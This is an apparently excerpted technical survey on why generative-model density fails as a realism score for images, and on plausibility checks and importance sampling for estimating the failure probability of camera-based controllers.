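Karczewski and colleagues also blurred each of 192 test photographs of faces at six strengths. Blurring always raised the density, and stronger blur raised it more. They then compared the log density of each of the 1,344 originals and blurred copies with its size as a PNG file. PNG is a lossless format that needs fewer bytes for smooth or repetitive pictures, so file size roughly measures how much information an image contains. The correlation was 97 per cent, with the smallest files having the highest densities.

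Six in seven of these images were blurred copies, and blur strongly affects both density and file size, so the figure overstates how closely the two agree for sharp photographs. In *Devil is in the Details*, Karczewski and colleagues repeated the comparison on images from EDM2 and found a correlation of at most 84 per cent. The correlation was highest when they used the density of codes that still contained some noise, and weaker for finished codes. Even so, file size accounts for much of the variation in density.

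Among ordinary samples, density mostly measures lack of detail, so denser images are smoother and have less texture. Images break down only at extremely low densities. Shortening a diffusion model's starting code usually raises the image's density. It also removes detail but leaves the scene the same.

### A patch of grass

A small example shows why smooth images are so dense. Take a 10-by-10-pixel patch of lawn in a greyscale image with 256 brightness levels. Blades and shadows make each pixel differ from the lawn's average brightness. Suppose these differences are independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 10 levels.

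The densest patch is the one in which every pixel has exactly the average brightness. Its density is e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, times that of a typical patch. But a camera pointed at the lawn has only about a 10^−15 chance of recording even a patch with half the usual contrast or less. The lawn almost always looks like grass because there are vastly more arrangements of blades than nearly smooth patches. Each arrangement has a lower density than the smooth patch, but together they account for almost all of the probability.

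Blurring moves a patch towards this smooth one. Replacing each 2-by-2 block of pixels with its average cuts the variance of the brightness to a quarter and raises the log density of a typical patch by 37.5. Larger blocks give a larger increase, up to the limit of 50.

Like the all-zero code, the uniform patch has the highest density but is almost never drawn. Real pixels are not independent, but many details in a photograph of a lawn, gravel or foliage could still have been different. Variational autoencoders produce blur for a different reason, because they decode one code into an average of several images.

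Compression explains the link with file size. The code that is shortest on average uses about −log₂ P bits for an image of probability P. A density model that fits its data well is therefore a good compressor, and its negative log densities should roughly follow the file sizes produced by any other reasonable compressor.

### Foreign images with high densities

Researchers had already met this problem when they tried to use density to recognise unfamiliar kinds of images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of images of animals and vehicles. They tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where fewer bits mean higher density. With 3,072 pixel values per image, the typical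 house number was about 10^994 times as dense as the typical CIFAR-10 image.

The same reversal appeared in a variational autoencoder and in PixelCNN, a network that predicts an image one pixel at a time. Averaging five separately trained flows did not remove it. The reversal was not symmetric, since a flow trained on house numbers did not assign a higher density to CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension, and fading a photograph towards grey also raised its density.

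Nalisnick and colleagues split the log density of the first flow into the density of the code and the correction for stretching. The codes of house numbers had slightly lower density than those of CIFAR-10 images, as they should, so the correction caused the reversal. The researchers also trained a flow that stretches the space equally for every image, so that p(z) and image density rank images identically. That flow still gave house numbers the higher density, so a tester cannot rely on p(z) alone to avoid the reversal.

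They attribute this to a difference in contrast between the two collections. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they lie closer to the middle of the distribution, as an image of a smooth patch of lawn does.

Later work gives a more general account. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reviews several explanations, including Le Lan and Dinh's proof that reversals can occur even with a perfect density model, and builds on one that uses entropy. If p is the model's density and q is the distribution of the foreign images, then

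average of −log p over foreign images = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the entropy of the foreign images, which is low if they vary little. KL(q ‖ p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly p fits them and is never negative. Foreign images can therefore have a high average density even when p fits them badly, if their entropy is low enough.

In Nalisnick and colleagues' results, a flow trained on house numbers uses 2.057 bits per dimension to encode new house numbers, which approximates their entropy. The CIFAR-10 flow uses 2.389 for the same images, so its poor fit adds about 0.33 bits. CIFAR-10 images have an entropy of about 3.46, and the difference of 1.41 bits between their entropy and that of the house numbers is much larger than the effect of the poor fit. But 0.33 bits per dimension is about 1,000 bits per image, so a tester who compared the two flows' densities would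 easily recognise the average house number.

Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) encountered the problem at the opposite end, among low-density images, in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*. They wanted to generate rare but realistic images. The diffusion model's own likelihood estimates did not help them find such images, because the estimates disagreed with both human judgement and common measures of how many similar images surround a given one. They instead measured density among the features of a classifier and steered the sampler towards low values. Strong steering alone produced poor pictures, since broken images also have a low density. When they added a second network that distinguishes real images from generated ones, the results were both rare and realistic. A low density can therefore mean either a broken image or a rare but realistic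 one that a tester would want to keep.

The problem comes partly from measuring density over pixels. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead estimates the density of a network's learned features. Better density models were mostly better at detecting images from outside the training distribution. The exception was ImageNet-200, where a single Gaussian did at least as well as the diffusion model.

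### How much density varies between photographs

The typical set selects codes of average density, which works for Gaussian codes because nearly all of them have similar log densities. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) found that the log densities of photographs vary widely, so a tester may not be able to avoid both extremes by accepting only images of average density.

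They trained a network that takes a noisy image and its noise level and returns the negative log density. Training matches two slopes of this function. The first is the slope with respect to the image, which an ordinary diffusion model also learns. The second is the slope with respect to the noise level, which puts the densities of very different kinds of image on a common scale. At the highest noise level every image is nearly pure Gaussian noise, whose density is known, and this fixes the remaining constant.

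The researchers applied the network to 50,000 grey test photographs from ImageNet, each with 4,096 pixels. The densest was about 10^14,000 times as dense as the least dense. For 50,000 random Gaussian codes with 4,096 entries, that ratio would be roughly 10^170.

Photographs with high density show a small object on a blank, often white, background, while those with the lowest density are full of fine texture. Changing an image's brightness has little effect on its density, but raising its contrast lowers the density. A constant grey image is at the top of the range and random noise is at the bottom, so neither very high nor very low density is a sign that an image is realistic.

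Textured photographs still turn up despite this large ratio because probability depends on volume as well as density. Guth and colleagues point out that the textured images must therefore occupy a volume larger by nearly the same factor. This is the same effect as in the grass example, but measured on real photographs.

These density estimates are fairly stable. When Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 photographs, both gave almost the same density to every image. Both networks could still share an error, and the researchers have not proved that their training method finds the true density. Computation is no longer a major obstacle, at least for small images. Their network processes 50,000 photographs in 12 seconds, while a standard diffusion network needs more than three hours.

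The finding weakens the case for a typicality test on images. A test that accepts both a cup on a white table and a gravel path must allow a very wide range of densities. Blurring the picture of the gravel path can raise its density a long way and still leave it within that range, so the test would accept many blurred pictures. Narrowing the range would make the test reject real scenes for being too plain or too detailed.

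The usual quality measures can also miss the spread of densities. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026), which designs artificial training images using the distribution that Guth and colleagues found, notes that FID does not determine this spread.

### Universal critics

Theis (2024) argues in *What makes an image realistic?* that neither probability nor typicality can define realism. One example is a program that simulates tosses of a coin biased slightly toward heads. Its most probable output is all heads, but anyone who saw that would suspect a bug. If the coin is fair, all sequences are equally probable, so the typical set contains every one of them, including all heads.

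Counting the heads would expose this bug, but checking more features does not solve the problem in general. Every sequence has some feature that no other sequence shares, so a tester who checked all such features would reject every sequence.

Theis traces both failures to the same mistake. Probability and typicality describe an image x on the assumption that it came from the distribution P. The tester wants to know whether it did. Theis therefore proposes a score called a universal critic:

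U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. The first term is the length of the best description of x, assuming that x came from P. If a much shorter description exists, U is large, and x probably came from somewhere else.

The lawn patch shows how the critic corrects the density. In the table, each program is assumed to need about 50 bits of instructions, plus any brightness values it has to list.

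| Patch of 100 pixels | −log₂ P | Shortest description K | Critic U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grass | 537 | about 590 | about −50 |
| Grass averaged in blocks of 2 by 2 | 483 | about 160 | about 320 |
| Uniform patch | 465 | about 50 | about 415 |

Ranking by density puts the uniform patch first and the ordinary grass last, and the critic reverses this order. The critic also flags pure noise presented as a photograph. Noise takes many bits to describe, but P assigns it such a low probability that the first term is larger than the number of bits needed.

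The critic amounts to a density ratio. K(x) is −log₂ S(x), where S is a mixture of all the distributions that a computer program can define, with more weight on simpler ones. U therefore compares P with every computable alternative at once. Comparing two flows does the same with a single alternative. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that a test based on such a ratio is the most powerful test for deciding between two given explanations.

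Theis extends the critic to batches of images, which would suit a tester with a list of failures. A faulty generator may keep producing the same believable picture. No single image reveals the fault, but a batch of identical pictures does, because it has a very short description. A generator that had memorised its training photographs, however, would pass the critic's test on each image, because those photographs are realistic.

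### Can a program approximate the critic?

No program can compute K(x) for every image, so a practical version needs a substitute. The simplest is the size of a compressed file. Theis reports that in 2020 Serrà and colleagues subtracted the PNG size from −log P, and that the tendency to rate images unlike the training data as more plausible virtually disappeared.

Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025), in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, show what such a substitute guarantees. They define a critic as any score δ for which the average of 2^δ(x), over images drawn from P, is at most one. Subtracting the file length of any lossless compressor whose files mark their own end from −log₂ P(x) gives a critic. An image drawn from P therefore scores k bits or more with a probability of at most 2^−k. If P is correct, a tester who rejects every failure above 20 bits would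 wrongly reject at most about one in a million. If P comes from a generator trained only on dry daylight scenes, the guarantee does not cover a wet runway at dusk.

The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the critic detects anything. In the lawn example, a compressor that stores each pixel separately needs 800 bits for every patch, so all three scores are negative and the critic accepts the uniform patch. A compressor that detects runs of equal brightness would expose the uniform patch but might fail to expose the block averages. For real images, density correlates closely with PNG size, so the score is a small difference between two large numbers, and errors in either can hide it. GANs do not provide a usable P.

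A tester could also combine critics that each look for one kind of fault. Hamdi and colleagues built one that checks the longest run of heads in a sequence of coin tosses, which is usually too short when people make the sequence up. They use the universal critic mainly in proofs about image compression, which don't require computing it. They show that a compression scheme can satisfy this critic, and so every weaker judge, including a human viewer. Hamdi and Gündüz (2026), in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination*, acknowledge that this theory models a signal as a series of independent symbols, which natural images are not.

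Failure searches are harder than sorting, because an optimiser exploits flaws in the score. Theis leaves open what a differentiable substitute for file size would look like and whether it would withstand optimisation. The nearest working example is score distillation, which adjusts a three-dimensional model until pictures of it fit a text description according to an image generator. The technique gives blurry scenes when it uses only the density for that description. It works best with very strong guidance, which in effect divides that density by the density over all descriptions. Theis interprets this ratio as an approximate critic, with the other descriptions as the alternatives. The ratio removes much of the blur, but the optimiser still exploits a weakness in it and tends to produce oversaturated colours.

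## Other ways to judge whether a failure image is plausible

Universal critics are hard to approximate, but testers can also use simpler checks. Some depend only on the latent code, while others compare the finished image with real ones or keep the search close to a real photograph.

### Testing the norm

A tester can use a latent code's norm in a two-sided significance test, which flags codes that are too short as well as too long. Bodin and colleagues note that the squared norm of a standard Gaussian code follows the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, where d is the code's dimension. The p-value is twice the probability that a random code's norm is at least as extreme in the same direction.

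Suppose a failing code has 512 entries and a norm of 20.5, so its squared norm is about 420. The probability that a random code is this short or shorter is about 0.0012, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0023. The code's log density is 46 above the average, so ranking by density would put it near the top, while the test flags it as suspiciously short.

Like density, the test can miss a rare cause of failure. In the earlier example of a code whose first entry is 5 while the other 511 are ordinary, the squared norm is about 536 and the p-value is 0.45.

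A search can also stay on the shell by rescaling the code after every step:

z ← √d z / ‖z‖

The search can then change only the code's direction. Plumerault and colleagues chose a hard limit on the norm over a penalty because the weight of a penalty is difficult to set. *Beyond Dataset Distillation* (2026) penalizes the difference between the norm and √d, and argues that any vector with about this norm is very likely to be a Gaussian sample. This doesn't follow from the fact that nearly all Gaussian samples have about this norm. The code with equal entries that gave Bodin and colleagues a broken image has it too. If a search fixes the norm, every code it finds passes the norm test.

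### Testing whether a code looks like noise

Bodin and colleagues compared several tests on nine kinds of faulty code, including the all-zero code, codes with equal or evenly spaced entries, codes with many repeated values, and codes in which a few entries were five times too large. The Cramér–von Mises test and the similar Kolmogorov–Smirnov test separated all nine kinds from random codes. The Shapiro–Wilk test, which statisticians often rate among the most powerful, accepted several of the faulty kinds. A chi-square test on a histogram of the entries rejected every faulty kind but also many good codes. The norm detected only a few kinds, and prior density could not distinguish faulty codes from random ones.

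The two successful tests would still accept a random code whose entries someone had sorted. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) looks for correlations instead. It cuts the code into pieces of equal length and checks that their mean is close to zero and their covariance close to the identity matrix. Seo and colleagues use a similar penalty. With m pieces z_i of k entries each, it is

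‖Σ̂ − I‖² / k, where Σ̂ = (z_1 z_1ᵀ + … + z_m z_mᵀ) / m

and ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries of the matrix. Both methods shuffle the entries at random before cutting. Shuffling turns a sorted code back into an ordinary-looking one, so this check would probably miss it too.

Seo and colleagues' third penalty would catch a sorted code. It uses a Fourier transform to split the code into frequency bands, from coarse patterns to fine ones, and measures the variance of the power across them. Random noise has equal power in each band on average, but a sorted code has most of its power in the coarsest bands. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) connects the two approaches by relating a flat power spectrum to zero correlation between entries at any fixed distance from each other.

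A search needs a separate plausibility check because its objective may keep improving while its images become distorted. *InpaintSLat* (2026) optimises the starting noise of a generator of three-dimensional objects to preserve part of an object while the generator redraws the rest. With more optimisation steps, the preserved part still matched, but the redrawn part became increasingly distorted. To counter this, the paper adds a penalty that pulls the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of the noise entries towards the Gaussian values of 0, 1, 0 and 3. A search that maximises a controller's error could distort its images in the same way.

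Even so, codes that pass tests of this kind can give distorted images, as Liu and colleagues found.

### Density among the codes of real images

The prior describes the codes that engineers intended a generator to use. Xu, Le and Samaras (2024), in *Assessing Sample Quality via the Latent Space of Generative Models*, instead measure how close a code z is to the codes z_1, …, z_n of training images. Their latent density score is

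D(z) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖z − z_i‖² / (2σ²))

The score uses 60,000 training codes and a σ of 20. It is high where many training codes lie nearby, so a low score can reveal a region that the prior covers but real images do not occupy.

How much it adds depends on how far the real codes depart from the prior. If they followed a standard Gaussian exactly, the average over many codes would approach a constant times

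exp(−‖z‖² / (2(σ² + 1)))

The score ranks codes exactly as prior density does, with the all-zero code at the top, except that the order can differ where the real codes form clusters or leave gaps. For StyleGAN2, Xu and colleagues passed random vectors through the first part of the generator and collected the intermediate codes, instead of using codes of real images. In that case, the score measures how common a code is for the generator.

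In autoencoders, GANs and latent diffusion models, the highest-scoring of 20,000 random codes per model produced clear images, while the lowest-scoring often produced blurred or distorted ones. Twelve people compared two sets of nine images with different scores, and 11 judged the higher-scoring set more realistic. That result is unlikely to be chance, but it is weak evidence that the score can rank two individual images with similar scores.

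Low scores do not always mean poor images. In a generator of medical images, the lowest-scoring images were mostly blank but not degraded. Xu and colleagues also warn that common cases score higher than rare ones, such as unusual animal species. In a runway generator, a wet surface at dusk could score low only because the training set contains few such images. A smaller σ reduces this effect by giving more weight to small local clusters. Xu and colleagues leave generators with many latent dimensions, including video models, to future work.

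The score's clearest advantage is speed. Computing it takes 0.4 milliseconds per code, compared with about 29 seconds to generate an image with the diffusion model, so a tester could discard codes before generating any images.

### Distance from real images

Other checks examine the finished image. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) converts each image into a list of features taken from a late layer of an image classifier. It then draws a sphere around each real image's features, just large enough to reach the third nearest real image. A generated image counts as realistic if its features fall inside at least one sphere.

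For a single image with features φ, the realism score is the largest value of

r_i / ‖φ − φ_i‖

over the real images, where φ_i holds the features of real image i and r_i is the radius of its sphere. If the radius is 10 and the generated image is 8 away, this ratio is 1.25 and the image lies inside. At a distance of 20 the ratio is 0.5. Isolated real images have very large spheres that would admit almost anything nearby, so the single-image score leaves out the largest ones.

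The score can catch a distorted image whose latent code looks ordinary, but it depends heavily on the features used to compute it. Xu and colleagues found no visible difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring images from generators of medical pictures and anime portraits, which look unlike the photographs used to train the classifier. The score may have the same problem with small grey runway images. Changing the features can even reverse a correlation. The related rarity score, which is the radius of the smallest nearest-neighbour sphere around a real image that contains the generated image, correlates negatively with FID under one feature network and positively under two others.

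Kynkäänniemi and colleagues preferred late features partly because these depend less on exactly where things are in the image. But a controller needs those positions to steer correctly. Moving the centreline by a metre changes the correct steering command but might barely change the score, so the check could accept an image drawn for the wrong vehicle position.

*Approximating Human Judgment of Generated Image Quality* (2019) computes several scores from different layers of a feature network and fits a combination of them to human ratings. A tester would need ratings for the kind of image being judged, and collecting them is slow.

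A GAN comes with another candidate, its discriminator. An ideal discriminator that saw equal numbers of real and generated images would return

p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

An ideal discriminator's score is a function of a density ratio, so it does not depend on the choice of coordinates. It measures how common an image is among real images relative to generated ones, rather than how realistic it is. Suppose half of the real runway images show a gap between dashes, but a generator with mode collapse produces only images of gaps. An ideal discriminator would then score a perfect picture of a gap at about one third, because the generator makes too many of them. If the generator matched the real images exactly, every image would score one half. In practice, a discriminator learns from images generated from random codes, so its score may be unreliable for images found by a search.

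### Searching near a real photograph

If a search starts from the code of a real photograph and makes only small changes, much of the scene should remain believable. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to driving scenes recorded by six cameras.

They encode each photograph and let the search change each entry of its code by at most 0.5. They then add moderate noise and run only the last 6 of the generator's 20 denoising steps, which leaves most of the original scene in place. More noise would allow bolder changes but would also start to move vehicles and buildings. A map of the real road layout guides the generator throughout, so the search does not add or remove lanes.

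A further penalty controls what kind of change the search makes. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and text in a common space, where a picture lies close to a matching description. If Δ is the change in the image's position in that space, t is the position of a description such as "a wet road surface", and n is that of a description of unwanted changes such as warped buildings, the penalty is

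1 − cos(Δ, t) + 0.5 × max(0, cos(Δ, n))

The first part is small when the image changes in the direction of the description. The last part discourages changes towards the unwanted description.

Wang and colleagues asked two vision-language models whether each of 200 altered images looked real. One model accepted 79.9 per cent of the altered images and 96.5 per cent of the unaltered photographs, and the other accepted 84.4 and 98.5 per cent. But the models often disagreed about which images were unrealistic. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.12 and 0.18. With these acceptance rates, the two would agree on about 71 per cent of altered images by chance, and a kappa in this range implies agreement on only about 75 per cent. Wang and colleagues point out that kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same, and that both models ranked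 the groups of images in the same order. The check is therefore useful for comparing methods, but too unreliable for accepting or rejecting a single failure.

The constraint also does not make the six camera views consistent with each other, so a shadow in the front camera's picture might not continue in the next one. And a search near recorded photographs cannot find failures in scenes that nobody recorded.

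### What people accept

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compares automatic checks with human judgement. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person can confidently give it a label that belongs to the task. This is a weaker requirement than realism, since a digitally altered image of a dog can look artificial and still be recognisable as a dog.

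They used five programs to generate images that classifiers got wrong, and 220 people judged the images, with two people judging each one. The images came from three tasks: handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ImageNet. The researchers also ran two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, which both rely on a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier. An image that the autoencoder reconstructs badly counts as invalid. Tonella and three colleagues originally developed SelfOracle for self-driving cars.

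The validators accepted 84 per cent of the images, and on average they agreed with people on 78 per cent of those on which both people gave the same verdict. This sounds good, but people had accepted most of the images anyway. Adding up the published counts for all three tasks gives 819 images that people accepted and 95 that they rejected:

| Validator | Valid images accepted | Invalid images rejected | Agreement with people |
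|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 603 of 819 | 40 of 95 | 70% |
| SelfOracle | 712 of 819 | 29 of 95 | 81% |
| Accepting every image | 819 of 819 | 0 of 95 | 90% |

A rule that accepted everything would have agreed with people more often than either validator. All 29 of SelfOracle's correct rejections were of house-number images from one program. It rejected 75 of that program's 76 images, including 46 that people could read. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, even though people rejected four of the ten images from one program that they agreed on among themselves. Riccio and Tonella explain that an autoencoder trained on such varied photographs learns to reconstruct almost any texture, including meaningless patchworks. Road scenes are also varied, so a validator of this kind could fail on them for the same reason.

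A valid image can still be a false failure. On average, only 38 per cent of the valid house-number images still showed the expected digit. In the other cases, the classifier may have been right to report a different digit. One program that searches latent codes produced valid images 90 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent of those showed the expected digit. For a camera-based controller, the vehicle's state takes the place of the label, and none of the validators checks whether the image matches that state.

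*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* repeated the human part of the study with 364 assessors and a single search method for all generators. It left out automatic validators because of the weaknesses Riccio and Tonella had found. An image counted as valid only if both its assessors accepted it. The table gives results for the larger of two step sizes. The first figure in each cell is the share of failures that were valid, and the second is the share that were valid and also showed the expected object.

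| Images | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 74% / 36% | 70% / 44% | 40% / 14% |
| House numbers | 39% / 12% | 36% / 18% | 23% / 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31% / 10% | 32% / 7% | 62% / 43% |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 100% / 64% | 84% / 27% | 94% / 53% |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 80% / 60% | 87% / 44% | 100% / 86% |

Of all 1,104 failures, 62 per cent were valid, and 33 per cent were valid and had the expected label. The autoencoder's high rate for teddy bears is based on only 14 images.

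The search had limited each code to the range of values the researchers had observed for that generator, so this precaution is not enough. Smaller steps did not reliably help either. They raised the autoencoder's share of valid CIFAR-10 images from 31 to 53 per cent but lowered the GAN's share of valid teddy bears from 84 to 74 per cent.

### Judging a whole sequence

None of these studies tested a plausibility check on closed-loop failures. The assessors saw single pictures made for classifiers, and Wang and colleagues' two models judged single moments. *WorldFailBench* covers closed-loop failures, but it tests the world model rather than a plausibility score.

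Checking each frame separately can miss an extremely unlikely sequence. Suppose a search uses 20 frames, each with a 512-entry code, and sets the first entry of every code to 2. A single entry of 2 or more occurs about once in 44 draws and barely changes the norm. But if the codes are independent, the chance of 20 such entries in a row is about 10^−33. Even a norm test on all 20 codes together would miss this, because the total squared norm rises by only 60, while its standard deviation is 143. A test on each entry's average across the frames would catch it, since an average of 2 is about nine standard deviations from zero.

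That test could also be wrong, because real frames are not independent. If the first entry controls daylight brightness, it should stay nearly constant for 20 seconds, and a sequence in which it jumps at random would be impossible. A tester therefore needs a model of how the scene changes over time before using the codes to judge a sequence.

The scene may also affect how the vehicle moves. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) uses diffusion models to change the appearance of a driving simulator and discards invalid images using a strict threshold. It assumes that the correct driving action stays the same when the appearance changes, and excludes snow and rain because they reduce grip. A sequence that shows snow while the simulated car brakes as if on dry asphalt is implausible even if every image looks real.

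Seo and colleagues come closest to testing whether failures found by a search could really happen. They simulated a car that moves at 1 metre per second and receives a steering command every 0.05 seconds. At each step, the car has a 20 per cent chance of turning opposite to the command. They trained a diffusion model with 1,024 noise entries to predict the next image of the scene, and searched its noise for ways the car could enter a forbidden circle. Because they knew the exact rules of motion, they could calculate whether the car could reach the circle from each of 5,000 starting positions and command sequences. They report that the search led the model to predict failures only when those failures were possible.

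The method was also applied to large video models of driving and robot manipulation, where it raised the share of serious outcomes detected from 54 to 94 per cent. When a robot used the results to avoid risky actions, its success rate rose from 39 to 71 per cent, which suggests that many of the imagined failures were informative.

In the test with the simulated car, however, the commands were fixed in advance, so no controller reacted to the generated pictures. The test also checked only whether a failure could happen, not how often. A crash that required the steering to reverse 20 times in a row would count as possible, although its probability is about 10^−14.

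## Estimating failure probability by importance sampling in latent space

A possible failure may be too rare to matter, so a tester also needs the failure probability, which is the chance that a code drawn at random from the prior makes the controller fail. Calculating it requires the prior density p(z), but the objections to using p(z) as a plausibility score do not apply here.

### Density as a weight

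Let F(z) be 1 if the controller fails on the code z and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is

P = ∫ F(z) p(z) dz

The integral adds up density times volume over all failing codes. In closed loop, z contains the codes for every frame in an episode, and the vehicle's starting state may also be random. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) similarly defines measures of a classifier's performance over a generator's latent space. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) treats the random code as natural variation in what the camera sees, such as lighting and perspective.

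In this formula, p(z) is a weight. A low density at a code means only that a small region around that code adds little to the total, whether or not the image looks real.

The failure probability P does not depend on the choice of latent coordinates, because changing coordinates leaves the product of density and volume unchanged. Suppose the code has one entry and the controller fails whenever that entry exceeds 4. Under a standard Gaussian prior, P is 3.2 × 10^−5. If the tester converts the entry to its percentile, every code has a density of 1 and the failing codes fill the interval from 0.999968 to 1, so P is still 3.2 × 10^−5.

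The tester draws latent codes, generates the images and runs the controller. None of this requires the image density or the generator's Jacobian, so the generator can even be a GAN. *Sampler-Robust Optimization under Generative Models* (2026) likewise writes an average under a generator as an average over latent draws. It distinguishes between the error due to finite sampling and the error in the generator. Importance sampling reduces only the error due to finite sampling.

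### The estimator

The simplest estimate draws N codes from the prior and takes the share that fail. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give its relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by P, as

√((1 − P) / (N P))

Estimating a failure probability of 3.2 × 10^−5 with a relative error of 10 per cent requires about 3.2 million runs. For a failure probability of 10^−9, the same relative error requires 10^11 runs.

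Importance sampling draws the codes from a proposal distribution q that produces more failures. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the integral gives

P = ∫ F(z) [p(z)/q(z)] q(z) dz

This is the average of F(z) p(z)/q(z) over codes drawn from q. The estimate is therefore

P̂ = (1/N) Σ F(z_i) w(z_i), where w(z) = p(z)/q(z)

The importance weight w corrects for drawing some codes more often than the prior would. Each term in the sum has an average of exactly P, so the estimate is unbiased for any N. The only condition is that q must be above zero at every failing code that the prior can produce. The relative error is the square root of

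(1/N) × (∫ F(z) p(z)²/q(z) dz / P² − 1)

In the example with a threshold of 4, the tester could use a Gaussian proposal centred at 4 with a standard deviation of 1. Half the draws then fail, compared with about one in 32,000 under the prior. The weight is exp(8 − 4z), which is 3.4 × 10^−4 at z = 4 and 6.1 × 10^−6 at z = 5. The integral of p²/q over the failing codes is e^16 times the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds 8, or 5.5 × 10^−9. Dividing by P² gives 5.5, so the relative error is √(4.5/N), which is 10 per cent after about 450 runs.

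The same number is enough for a code with 512 entries if only the first affects the controller and the proposal shifts only that entry. The other 511 have the same distribution under p and q, so their densities cancel in the weight. Chance differences in those entries therefore don't affect the weight, though they can hide how rare the cause of a failure is when a tester ranks failures by density.

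The centre of this proposal has 4 in its first entry and zeros elsewhere, so it is also the most likely failure. Its norm of 4 is far smaller than is typical of the codes used to train the generator, but codes drawn around it have ordinary norms of about 23. The most likely failure can therefore be a good centre for a proposal even if it is a poor example to inspect. In practice, a tester rarely knows which entries matter, and small errors in hundreds of entries can make the importance weights extremely unequal.

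The best possible proposal is the failure distribution:

q*(z) = F(z) p(z) / P

The ideal proposal distribution is the latent prior restricted to codes that cause failure, divided by the failure probability P. Every code drawn from it fails and has an importance weight of exactly P, so a single run would give the right answer. This distribution can't be used directly because its formula contains the unknown P, but adaptive methods can try to approximate it.

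A proposal that misses some of the failures can make the estimate too low. Suppose the controller also fails when the entry is below −4, which doubles the true probability to 6.3 × 10^−5. The proposal centred at 4 produces such a code about 6 times in 10^16 draws, so in practice the tester gets half the true value and can't detect the error from the weights. The estimate is still unbiased in theory, but only because those extremely rare draws would have weights above 10^10.

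Centring half of the draws at −4 solves the problem, and about 450 runs are again enough. Corso and colleagues recommend dividing p(z) by the average density of all the proposals, which gives lower variance than dividing by the density of only the proposal that produced the code. They also describe defensive importance sampling, which includes the prior among the proposals. If half the draws come from the prior, no weight can exceed 2, and the variance is at most about twice that of plain sampling.

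### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds a proposal automatically. The tester chooses a family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and the method looks for the member q_θ with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the failure distribution. This is equivalent to maximizing the average log density of the failing codes under q_θ. At first there may be no failing codes to fit, so the method approaches the failure region in stages. This requires a function f(z) that measures how close the controller came to failing, with failure when f exceeds γ.

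1. Draw N codes from the current proposal, starting with the prior, and run the controller on each.
2. Sort the codes by f and set a temporary threshold that a fixed share of them exceed, for example 10 per cent. If this threshold is above γ, use γ instead.
3. Give each code above the threshold its importance weight p(z)/q(z).
4. Choose the parameters θ that maximise the weighted sum of log q_θ(z_i) over these codes. For a Gaussian, the new centre is their weighted average.
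5. Repeat until the threshold reaches γ, then estimate P from the failures and their weights.

The one-entry example uses a 10 per cent share, a spread fixed at 1 and enough draws to make sampling error negligible. The temporary thresholds are 1.28, 3.04 and 4, and the centre moves from 0 to 1.76, then 3.32 and finally 4.23. The final proposal, centred at 4.23, needs about 450 runs for a relative error of 10 per cent, about the same as a proposal centred at 4.

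Fitting the spread as well would give the estimate infinite variance here. The failing codes cluster just above 4, with a standard deviation of 0.22. A Gaussian that narrow falls off much faster than the prior, so the weights of larger codes grow without limit. Any spread below 0.71 also gives infinite variance. Keeping the spread at 1 or mixing in the prior avoids the problem.

### Importance sampling in a flow's latent space

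The choice of coordinates can affect how easily a simple proposal fits the failing codes, although it does not affect the failure probability. Kruse and colleagues tested this with normalizing flows trained on simulation outcomes. They compared Gaussian-type proposals in the flow's latent space with the same kind of proposal in the original outcome space.

They used three systems:

- A wheeled robot, described by its position and heading (three numbers), drives for 40 seconds. It reverses its turning direction at random partway through, which splits the outcomes into two groups.
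- A racing car, described by eight numbers, drifts around a corner.
- An F-16 fighter, described by 12 numbers, dives towards the ground until an automatic system pulls it up.

To decide quickly whether an outcome is a failure, Kruse and colleagues collected example points from each failure region and found the smallest ellipsoid that contains them. For the latent methods, they first mapped the points through the inverse of the flow, then fitted the ellipsoid to the resulting codes and counted any code inside it as a failure.

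They ran the cross-entropy method and sequential importance sampling in both spaces. Sequential importance sampling keeps a set of samples instead of fitting a single formula. In each round it copies samples with large weights, drops those with small weights, and moves the copies by random steps that suit the next, stricter threshold.

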